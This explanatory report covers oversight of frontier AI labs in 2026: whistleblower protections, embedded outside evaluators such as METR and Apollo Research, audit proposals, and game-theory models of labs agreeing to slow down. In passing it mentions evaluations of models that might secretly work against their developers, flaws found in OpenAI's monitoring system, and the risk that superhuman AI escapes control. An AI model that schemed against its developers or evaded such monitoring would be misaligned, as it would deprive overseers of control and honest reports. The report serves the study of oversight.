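Removing gagging clauses is the easiest remedy, because a lab can still protect its trade secrets and model weights, and staff can warn people about a danger without revealing either. Labs should also ensure that critics can take part in share sales. Employees of a private company such as OpenAI can usually sell shares only when the company organises a sale, so managers could punish a critic by leaving her out. But staff who are free to speak may still lack the time or computing power to find problems worth reporting.

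A protected compute budget deals with that, as long as managers can't divert it. A fixed amount also becomes a smaller share as a lab grows. A safety team that is guaranteed 2,000 chips has 20% of a fleet of 10,000 but only 2% of a fleet of 100,000. The lab should therefore promise a share of current capacity, let its scheduling software reserve it automatically, and report every exception to the board. The Superalignment team had a public promise but no such means of enforcing it. The drawback is that a team may waste its reserved share on weak experiments in order to keep it.

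Tying bonuses to safety is riskier. A bonus for having no incidents rewards people for hiding them, and a bonus for each report rewards trivial ones. Transocean paid its executives safety bonuses for 2010 because its overall injury figures were good, even though an explosion on its Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people that year. Delayed pay is harder to manipulate. Since the 2008 financial crisis, British and EU rules have made banks hold back part of senior bankers' bonuses for years, and the banks can cancel that part if serious misconduct comes to light. A lab could do the same with the bonuses of executives who approve a launch, cancelling the delayed part if outside reviewers find that the executives ignored a warning.

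Moving capability researchers to safety work lets people who know the models well look for faults, and it slows the lab's progress a little. Anthropic made a similar move with product engineers in 2026. A lab can easily announce such a move and then reverse it at the next deadline. Researchers will also avoid moving if a year on safety counts against promotion, so the lab should keep their pay and grade unchanged and set a minimum term. An auditor could ask for the names of everyone who moved and check where they were working six months later.

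## Letting outside evaluators and auditors in

An auditor can check where reassigned researchers are working only if the lab lets her see its staff records. Outsiders have mostly had only public documents and a model to test. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let some outsiders work inside their companies, with access close to an employee's. How much this reveals depends on what the outsiders are there to do, who chose them and what they may publish.

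### Testing, compliance review and audit

| Job | Question | Access needed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | Can this model do something dangerous? | The model, with and without its safeguards | Whether the lab will act on the result |
| Compliance review | Did the lab follow its own framework? | Policies, test records, launch approvals and staff | Whether the framework is strict enough |
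| Organisational audit | Does the company as a whole control its risks? | All of the above, plus training processes, security, use of computing power and board records | Whether the answer still holds after the next major change |

When a filter blocks a dangerous request, testers can't see whether the model could have carried it out. Anthropic therefore gives models with reduced safeguards to outside testers who assess hacking ability. If a tester gets such a model to write a working attack, the model has that ability, but a failed attempt doesn't rule it out, because a more skilful tester might succeed.

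The result of a compliance review depends heavily on who picks the records. Suppose a lab skipped a required check on 5 of its last 50 model updates. A reviewer who examines 10 updates at random will miss all five about 31% of the time. If the lab chooses the 10, the reviewer may never find them.

An audit can find faults that the other two jobs would miss, such as nobody having the power to delay a launch.

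The best-known outside evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, with about 35 employees. It tests models, reviews labs' risk reports and investigates incidents. METR says it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments.

### The January 2026 proposal for auditing

Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation between labs, now leads AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and 47 others, proposes audits of four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. For each, the auditor would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would include models the company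 uses only internally.

The four AI Assurance Levels indicate how much an auditor had to take on trust. At level 1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the leading developers. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

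Audit findings would also expire, so if an auditor approved a lab's release system in March and the lab replaced it in May, the approval would lapse.

Much of the proposal comes from older industries. Companies already show confidential records to financial auditors, possible buyers and product-testing laboratories under strict terms. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can punish them. The proposal calls for a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, and for a waiting period before people move between auditing and the AI industry.

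Some of the 48 contributors work for organisations that could do these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions, and may gain if auditing grows. But they also ask for a body that could take away an auditor's accreditation, which would be against the interests of careless auditors.

### Compliance reviews, and why staff hold back

A compliance review is a smaller job, and a lab could start one sooner. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, set out what a lab would have to decide, with a minimal and a comprehensive version of each choice:

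| Decision | Minimal | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm with specialists in the field |
| Evidence | Published policies and organisation charts | Also internal reports, interviews and technical systems |
| Method | Read the framework as written | Turn it into a detailed list of controls and check each one |
| Publication | Announce that a review took place | Publish a summary and give details to key parties |
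| Response to a breach | Delay nothing | Delay certain actions until key areas comply |
| Timing | Whenever the lab wants | Every 12 months |

The minimal version is cheap, but an outsider would learn from it only that somebody had read the policy. In the comprehensive version, a promise to "test regularly" might become a control requiring a dated report every three months, signed by a named person. The accountants can trace the signatures, and the specialists can judge whether the tests were any good.

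Interviews are harder to get right. Homewood and colleagues list self-censorship by employees among the practical obstacles, although they also cite research in which staff told reviewers about problems they had kept from senior managers. An employee at a frontier lab has reasons to hold back. The reviewer will leave after a few weeks, but the employee's manager will still decide her promotion and may be able to recognise her from a detail in the report. A candid answer could also end up in a lawsuit.

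Homewood and colleagues suggest that the lab appoint a staff member to help the reviewers save time. Interviewees could be less candid if that person arranges the interviews or sits in on them. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The reviewers should also choose whom to interview, and talk to enough people that no manager can work out who said what.

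### How embedded evaluators came about

On 12 September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord, which calls for independent reviews.

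The promises did not settle who would control the findings. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control". But two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals.

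Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. With new firms, it kept the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it was seeking only the removal of confidential information, not approval over the full text.

These are the main appointments whose tasks are known:

| Lab | Evaluator | Task | Terms |
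|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with employee-like access, who publish without approval |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Narrow access, and approval needed to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty, Accenture's AI business | Testing models' abilities, safeguards and behaviour | Early stage, with more limited rights than METR |
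| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Access to records and saved versions of the model from that run |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

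OpenAI also signed an agreement with Transluce, another evaluator, and was planning a second project in which METR would examine its monitoring.

### Whether the access was "employee-like"

Anthropic came close to keeping its promise in METR's case. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a six-person METR team this access. The team received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees may talk to the team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

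Anthropic does not let METR's team see customer data, legally privileged material or its models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share even this, after internal approval, if the need is great enough.

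OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are narrower. They give assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each project needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements did not fulfil Altman's promise. OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the Accord and did not mention that promise.

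Mowshowitz's reading fits the terms of METR's first project at OpenAI, which covers a single training run. If METR's staff found a fault in that run, they would have to negotiate for access to another run to check for the same fault, whereas an employee could ask a colleague. OpenAI calls the project a first phase, and the access may widen.

It is already better than what OpenAI offered in the summer, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its monitoring system. OpenAI's staff accompanied them on site and lent them devices that never left the building, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

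### Who selects and pays the evaluator

Both companies chose their own evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. A lab that dislikes one evaluator's methods can hire another. To prevent this, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard contract terms and disclosure of all financial ties. A regulator could also assign evaluators from an approved list, though it would need enough good ones.

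Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a useful test of this. It normally charges for its work, but Reuters' account of the negotiations gave no payment terms. Even a $50 million fee would be less than 0.1% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion, but it could matter a great deal to Faculty, the much smaller business that does the evaluating.

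Accenture's other business with Anthropic may create a larger conflict of interest than any fee. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership under which Accenture would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. A damaging report on Claude could make it harder for Accenture to sell services built on the model. Financial auditors have had this problem too. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work, and Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal.

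Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical because evaluators are useful only if people trust their reports. Accenture could support this by publishing the fee and the value of its other dealings with Anthropic.

METR has different conflicts. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, and gives these reasons:

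- Personal ties. METR has itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw.
- Free computing. METR takes no cash from labs but accepts tokens, the units in which labs sell the use of their models. Gyges thinks these are worth millions of dollars.
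- Donors. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving paid for. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, have invested in Anthropic, where its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving meant the money for METR but admits having no proof.
- Size and power. METR has few people to watch a company of thousands, and Anthropic can ask them to leave.

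METR confirms on its website that labs give it access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. ETV Bharat reported that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments. Anthropic keeps the six embedded researchers' work separate from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with the company on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but doesn't address conflicts of interest arising from friendships or shared donors. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts, which would address them better.

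METR's findings are some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. In May it criticised the staff survey behind Anthropic's claim of very low risk from automated research, because of the small sample and how the questions were asked. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but concluded that the public report understated how fast progress was accelerating.

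Evaluators' need for access may influence them more than friendship does, and it would put pressure even on an evaluator with no friends at any lab. METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in took six days, though they had planned only two. They received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

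### What evaluators may publish

Anthropic gives outside evaluators one of three levels of publication rights. Only those at the lowest level need its approval to publish, but Anthropic can require evaluators at the two higher levels to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly that a removal was unjustified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

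At OpenAI, Apollo may likewise explain how redactions weaken its conclusions, and OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can verify it independently. If an engineer says that her team ignored an alert, Apollo would need the log or OpenAI's confirmation to publish the claim. Apollo can, however, report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

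METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best example so far of how much outside evaluators can learn from access, and how much redaction can keep from readers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people. Over eleven weeks from August, the team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The project was separate from the embedded team's work.

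METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9.

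Outsiders could not have produced METR's estimate, because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this is why it was higher than the figure of 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that there was a single jump with Mythos and no lasting acceleration.

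Access also helped METR discount some dramatic evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

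METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including METR's analysis of bottlenecks. METR had found no convincing sign that a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas would slow progress within 12 months, but it had changed its view several times and was not confident in the conclusion. With that analysis redacted, readers can't check whether METR had good reasons to dismiss a possible bottleneck.

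METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing. After the summer test of OpenAI's monitoring, by contrast, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators had no right to disclose the redactions independently.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing personally, argues that heavy redaction is worrying even when the evaluator is honest. Methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI are not settled in the way that accounting rules are for financial auditors, so other researchers need to see the evidence to find mistakes in the methods and improve them. A second evaluator with access to the full report could check METR's reasoning without revealing Anthropic's methods to rivals, but this would do less to develop shared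 standards.

### After a bad finding

An outside evaluator's criticism may come too late to affect the decision it concerns. METR published its objections to Anthropic's February Risk Report in May, after the company had relied on the report's conclusion for about three months.

Homewood and colleagues' middle course could prevent this by delaying certain actions until the lab complies in a few key areas. For example, a missing test for biological weapons should delay a launch, but a missed training session need not. The lab and the evaluator would have to agree on the key areas beforehand, because a lab two weeks from a launch will be tempted to call any breach minor.

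Evaluators should send serious findings to the board directly and in full, since managers may otherwise soften them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving unredacted reports to boards and, in some cases, regulators. The contract should also pay for a return visit so that the evaluator can verify fixes such as OpenAI's patches to its monitoring.

An evaluator also needs protection from dismissal. A contract could guarantee access for two years and require the lab to publish its reasons if it ends that access early. This would not stop a lab determined to get rid of its critics, which is one reason Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators.

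## Agreeing with rivals to slow down

An embedded evaluator can confirm that a lab is holding back, but the lab will still lose ground if its rivals don't slow down too. The heads of four frontier labs agreed in September 2026 that development should slow down, but agreeing on how is harder because each lab has to expect the others to keep to the agreement.

### Five factors that favour cooperation

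Askell and colleagues describe a choice between cooperating, which means keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, and defecting, which means cutting it to go faster. A lab compares four outcomes: both labs cooperate (worth a to it), it cooperates alone (b), it defects alone (c), or both defect (d). If it thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p, it does better to cooperate when:

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

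Suppose a lab's payoff is 10 if both labs cooperate (a), 2 if it cooperates alone (b), 12 if it defects alone (c) and 4 if both defect (d). Defecting is then worth 2 more whatever the rival does, so no amount of trust makes cooperation worthwhile. If fines or lost customers reduce c to 8, the lab does better by cooperating once it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to cooperate. If some protection against being left behind also raises b to 3, a probability of just over a third is enough.

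Each part of the formula corresponds to one of the five factors. In late 2026 the labs' position on each is roughly this:

- Trust (p) is low. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, complained in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the company makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has a motive to go on distrusting OpenAI.
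- Shared gains (a) could be large. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. A lab that expects Chinese developers to use the same time to catch up will see less benefit.
- Exposure (the loss if b is low) is high. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Labs with huge computing bills can afford less delay.
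- The advantage from defecting (c) is also high. Askell and colleagues note that close competitors make the problem worse, and recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into a large one.
- Shared losses (a low d) favour cooperation most. A catastrophe would hit every lab, and a smaller accident at one could turn the public against all of them. But this only helps if the labs agree that the danger is serious.

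Askell and colleagues expect trust between labs to encourage more trust, and betrayal to encourage distrust. If one lab takes a visible risk by trusting another, the other has a reason to respond in kind. A lab may mistake an accident or a misunderstanding for cheating, so some forgiveness is useful to avoid starting a cycle of distrust.

In 2018, OpenAI made an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before it did. To keep that promise, OpenAI would have to accept that a rival was both ahead and careful, which is hard for a company that distrusts its rivals.

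### When two companies can pace themselves

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked whether two companies that care only about profit could slow to a safe speed without government help. In their model, each company chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed between 0 and 1.

There is no danger as long as the more capable company does not get ahead of safety knowledge. Once it does, a disaster may happen at any time and end both companies' profits for good. Until a disaster happens, a company's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. The companies are pacing if both advance exactly as fast as safety knowledge.

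Suppose a year at full speed raises a company's own profits at a rate of 60% and lowers its rival's at a rate of 40%. Suppose also that safety advances at half of full speed, and that the risk of disaster is the same no matter how far ahead of safety the companies are.

If both rivals race instead of pacing, each gains half a year of extra progress every year, worth half the difference between 60% and 40%, or 10% a year. When the risk of disaster is below 10% a year, both do better by racing than by pacing, so pacing cannot last.

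A company that slows down while its rival races gives up half of 60%, or 30% a year. It will slow down only if the risk is above 30% a year.

| Risk of disaster when ahead of safety | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Racing |
| 10% to 30% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 30% a year | Pacing |

In the middle range, both companies would rather pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh give a case in which the leader slows until its rival catches up and then starts racing again. The leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The difference is only 1.5%, but a company that cares only about profit will still race.

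Both companies can keep pacing in this range if each expects the other to respond to cheating. In what game theorists call a grim trigger strategy, both pace until one races, and then both race forever. The threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that is racing.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that, below the lower limit, constant racing is the only possible outcome for two level companies that care very little about the distant future. With the example's figures, the companies would have to discount future profits by about 250% a year for the proof to apply. It does not rule out other arrangements between more patient companies. In the middle range, patient companies may earn more by taking turns to push ahead than by pacing. Taking turns carries some risk of disaster, so the best agreement for the companies may not be the safest for everybody else.

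Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because companies then have less to gain from advancing capabilities faster than safety. Pacing is also easier to sustain when companies are more patient. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leader may keep racing even when the risk is high, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. This favours agreeing on a pace early.

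### Why hidden progress undermines pacing

A grim trigger works only if each company can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore added a delay between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival cannot see the model, so a company can race in secret. If developing safely is half as fast as racing, six months of secret racing gives a company a lead of three months of full-speed progress, which it keeps even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out.

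Their formula gives the longest delay at which pacing still holds. With the example's figures and future profits discounted by 30% a year, the results are:

| Risk of disaster when ahead of safety | Longest delay at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 11% a year | 3 months |
| 12% a year | 6 months |
| 15% a year | 15 months |
| 20% a year | 35 months |

Openness therefore matters most when companies think the danger is barely high enough to justify slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay by reporting progress before release.

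They assume that a hidden AI model is harmless until its release. The break-in at Hugging Face involved an unreleased research model, so secret racing is more dangerous to the public than they assume. It is also riskier for the company that cheats, which may make cheating a little less attractive.

In the 2013 race model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, knowing more about rivals could make disaster more likely. Teams choose their level of safety only once and one of them wins permanently, so nobody can punish a team that cuts safety on learning that it is close behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies watch each other continuously and can change speed at any time, and the race has no end. Knowing more about rivals helps there because companies can detect cheating while there is still time to respond.

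The 2013 model fits better if recursive self-improvement could soon give one lab a decisive lead, because the threat of racing later would then be a weak deterrent. If the competition will go on for years, the 2026 model is more suitable. In either case, an agreement could reduce the danger by having evaluators report only whether each lab is within the agreed limit, so that rivals would learn about cheating without learning exactly how far behind the leader they were.

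### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

Gan estimates how much an agreement could slow the labs in the scenario with three labs and a 75% chance of catastrophe. Racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that served the labs' joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%. The rule doesn't account for harm to everyone else, so a rule for the public's benefit might slow the labs even more.

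Besides impatience, the labs race mainly because each can win a larger share of the prize by arriving earlier and because each counts only its own part of the harm its speed may cause. At the racing speed, one more month of delay would cut the total hazard (a running sum of the monthly risk) by 0.083. If impatience and uncounted harm were the only factors, a lab would turn down a month's delay only if it cut the hazard by less than 0.0075. The contest for the prize accounts for the difference.

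Removing the contest would close more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. But that share depends on which cause Gan removes first, and it averages 65% over both orders. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the share falls to 69% and the average to 44%.

Gan set the strength of the contest to produce the assumed racing speed, so the contest had to account for whatever the other causes did not. The percentages therefore describe the scenario better than they describe the real industry. The model also can't produce the assumed racing speed if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%.

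In the model, rules that don't reduce competition between labs achieve much less. If every lab had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety research, up from 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. If just one lab adopted the slower pace, its rivals would slow only partway to match it. Even if every lab halved its computing power for capability research, the 18 months would stretch only to about 22, because the labs' supply of chips keeps growing.

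### Four ways to set the pace

In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic proposed several ways to limit speed or capability. The proposals would affect labs differently:

| Mechanism | What it measures | Who could check it | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on pretraining loss | How well a model predicts text it has not seen | An outsider with access to the model and a common test | Labs that have not reached the limit, and labs that gain most from later training |
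| Waiting period | Days before a new model may help build the next | An outsider with access to internal logs | Labs that rely least on AI for research |
| Evolving capability limit | How far AI exceeds people, using loss and other tests | OpenAI has named nobody | Labs that have not reached the limit |
| Safeguards tied to capability | Dangerous abilities and the protections against them | A public agency or licensed testers | Labs with strong safeguards and money for testing |

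Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the limit on loss in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Loss, also called log-perplexity, falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token, a short piece of text. On the usual scale, GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 means it gave the correct token a typical probability of about 37%. GPT-4 reached 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or a typical probability of about 47%.

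Pachocki expects further powerful abilities to appear as loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68, but does not know what they will be. Under this proposal, labs would agree not to go below a certain loss until they reached a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. The limit would apply regardless of how much of the research AI had done, so nobody would need to decide when self-improvement had become "full". Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

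OpenAI measured its losses on its own private code, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Microsoft's AI chief told PYMNTS that labs' scores are not directly comparable, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found no such figures from other labs. An evaluator could test every lab's models on the same secret text and score them per character, since labs divide text into tokens differently. The test would still favour labs that had trained on similar text.

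A harder problem is that models also improve after pretraining. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In between, the company learned to train models that reason step by step, and a limit on loss would barely have restrained that progress. Such a limit would still have one advantage over a limit on computing power, which becomes less effective as labs keep finding ways to get more from the same chips.

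Anthropic waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model help build later ones, but the wait does not apply to safety work. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, and compares waiting to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

A wait of fixed length slows a lab proportionally more as its development cycle gets shorter. If a lab produces a new model every 120 days, a 14-day wait adds at most 12% to the cycle, and probably less because older models can continue the research. If AI shortened the cycle to 10 days, the same wait could more than double it.

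Evaluators could check the rule by searching logs for uses of the new model, but they would need to decide what counts as safety work. A tool that finds faults in a training run, for example, makes the next model both safer and easier to build. A lab could also split one large improvement into several small ones and argue that none was a new frontier model.

Altman and Brockman go further, proposing an evolving limit on how much smarter than people AI may become, which would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. They think a system far beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if its developers had aligned it perfectly. They favour loss as the main measure, alongside other tests, and want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the models.

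A limit relative to people is hard to define, because a model can be far better than any mathematician and still make mistakes that a child would not. The plan also depends on the labs' agreement. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the plan has no initial limit, verifier or penalty. Whoever defined the tests would strongly influence which lab had to stop first.

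Altman and Brockman also want labs to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. This requirement is closest to pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's sense, because a lab may advance as fast as its safety work allows. It also gives the leader a reason to invest in safeguards, whereas under a fixed limit the leader has to stop while its rivals catch up. However, deciding whether the safeguards are good enough is difficult and takes far more judgement than counting days.

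Amodei would put this judgement in the hands of the law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises his five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or an internal use.
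3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A new, much more capable model may not help build its successors for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency can extend the wait.
5. Regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei prefers such thresholds to limits on computing power but has not proposed any figures. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports audited risk assessments but doubts that the rules as described would be effective, because a company could meet the requirements with a report that revealed little. The draft bill that Anthropic had already given to a few congressional offices left out the ideas on pacing. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team,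 said the ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become legislation.

### What labs have done so far

The clearest example of a lab slowing itself down is Anthropic, which postponed training its next model until January. The delay is at least six weeks, and the company may extend it. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic also postponed full internal use of another frontier model and paused general releases of new ones. It used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Diario TI reports that dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others will follow, including leaders of capability research.

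Outsiders have only Anthropic's word that it would otherwise have started in November. A lab that was short of chips, or whose design was not ready, could describe an unavoidable delay as a voluntary one. Even if the delay was voluntary, Anthropic may have used the chips for other capability research. METR's embedded team could compare the company's plans from before the decision with how it used its computers afterwards. Until somebody does, rivals have little reason to treat the delay as a concession they should match.

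Rivals also can't rely on the steps continuing, because Amodei presents them as experiments. Six weeks is long enough for a competitor to gain ground. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei had not yet announced the delay, so the releases were not a response to it.

OpenAI has also held back without an agreement. Besides its two pauses in training, it abandoned the launch of Astra's successor in September after the model did worse in safety tests, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. When two labs slow down at different times and for their own reasons, each has little assurance about what the other will do in future.

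Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They promised four layers of safety controls and audits. Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Gan points out that the Accord contains no penalties and does not limit speed. In Gan's model, the Accord would not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much as before from going faster. The audits could still reduce risk by improving safety work. Altman hopes discussions of pretraining loss can contribute to the common standards the labs promised under the Accord.

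The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has wider support but weaker terms. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. An agreement to slow down without Google would leave out one of the three leading labs.

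The labs also have a standing organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members develop common safety practices, and in 2025 they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing this information could build trust and help labs recognise a shared danger, but the Forum cannot order a member to delay a model.

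Experience in other industries suggests that the power to enforce an agreement matters. Askell and colleagues compare the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations with Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's voluntary programme, which is generally considered less successful. One possible reason is that the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the programme and impose penalties.

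### Competition law and the charge of a cartel

Companies that agree to slow down may break the law. American and European competition law forbids many agreements in which rivals limit what they produce, because customers then pay more or wait longer for better products. Amodei thinks some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

An agreement between labs to slow down may break antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that competitors could not justify limiting competition by arguing that competition itself was unsafe.

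Agreements about technology can also harm the public. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A similar agreement between AI labs could hold back safety features as well as dangerous abilities.

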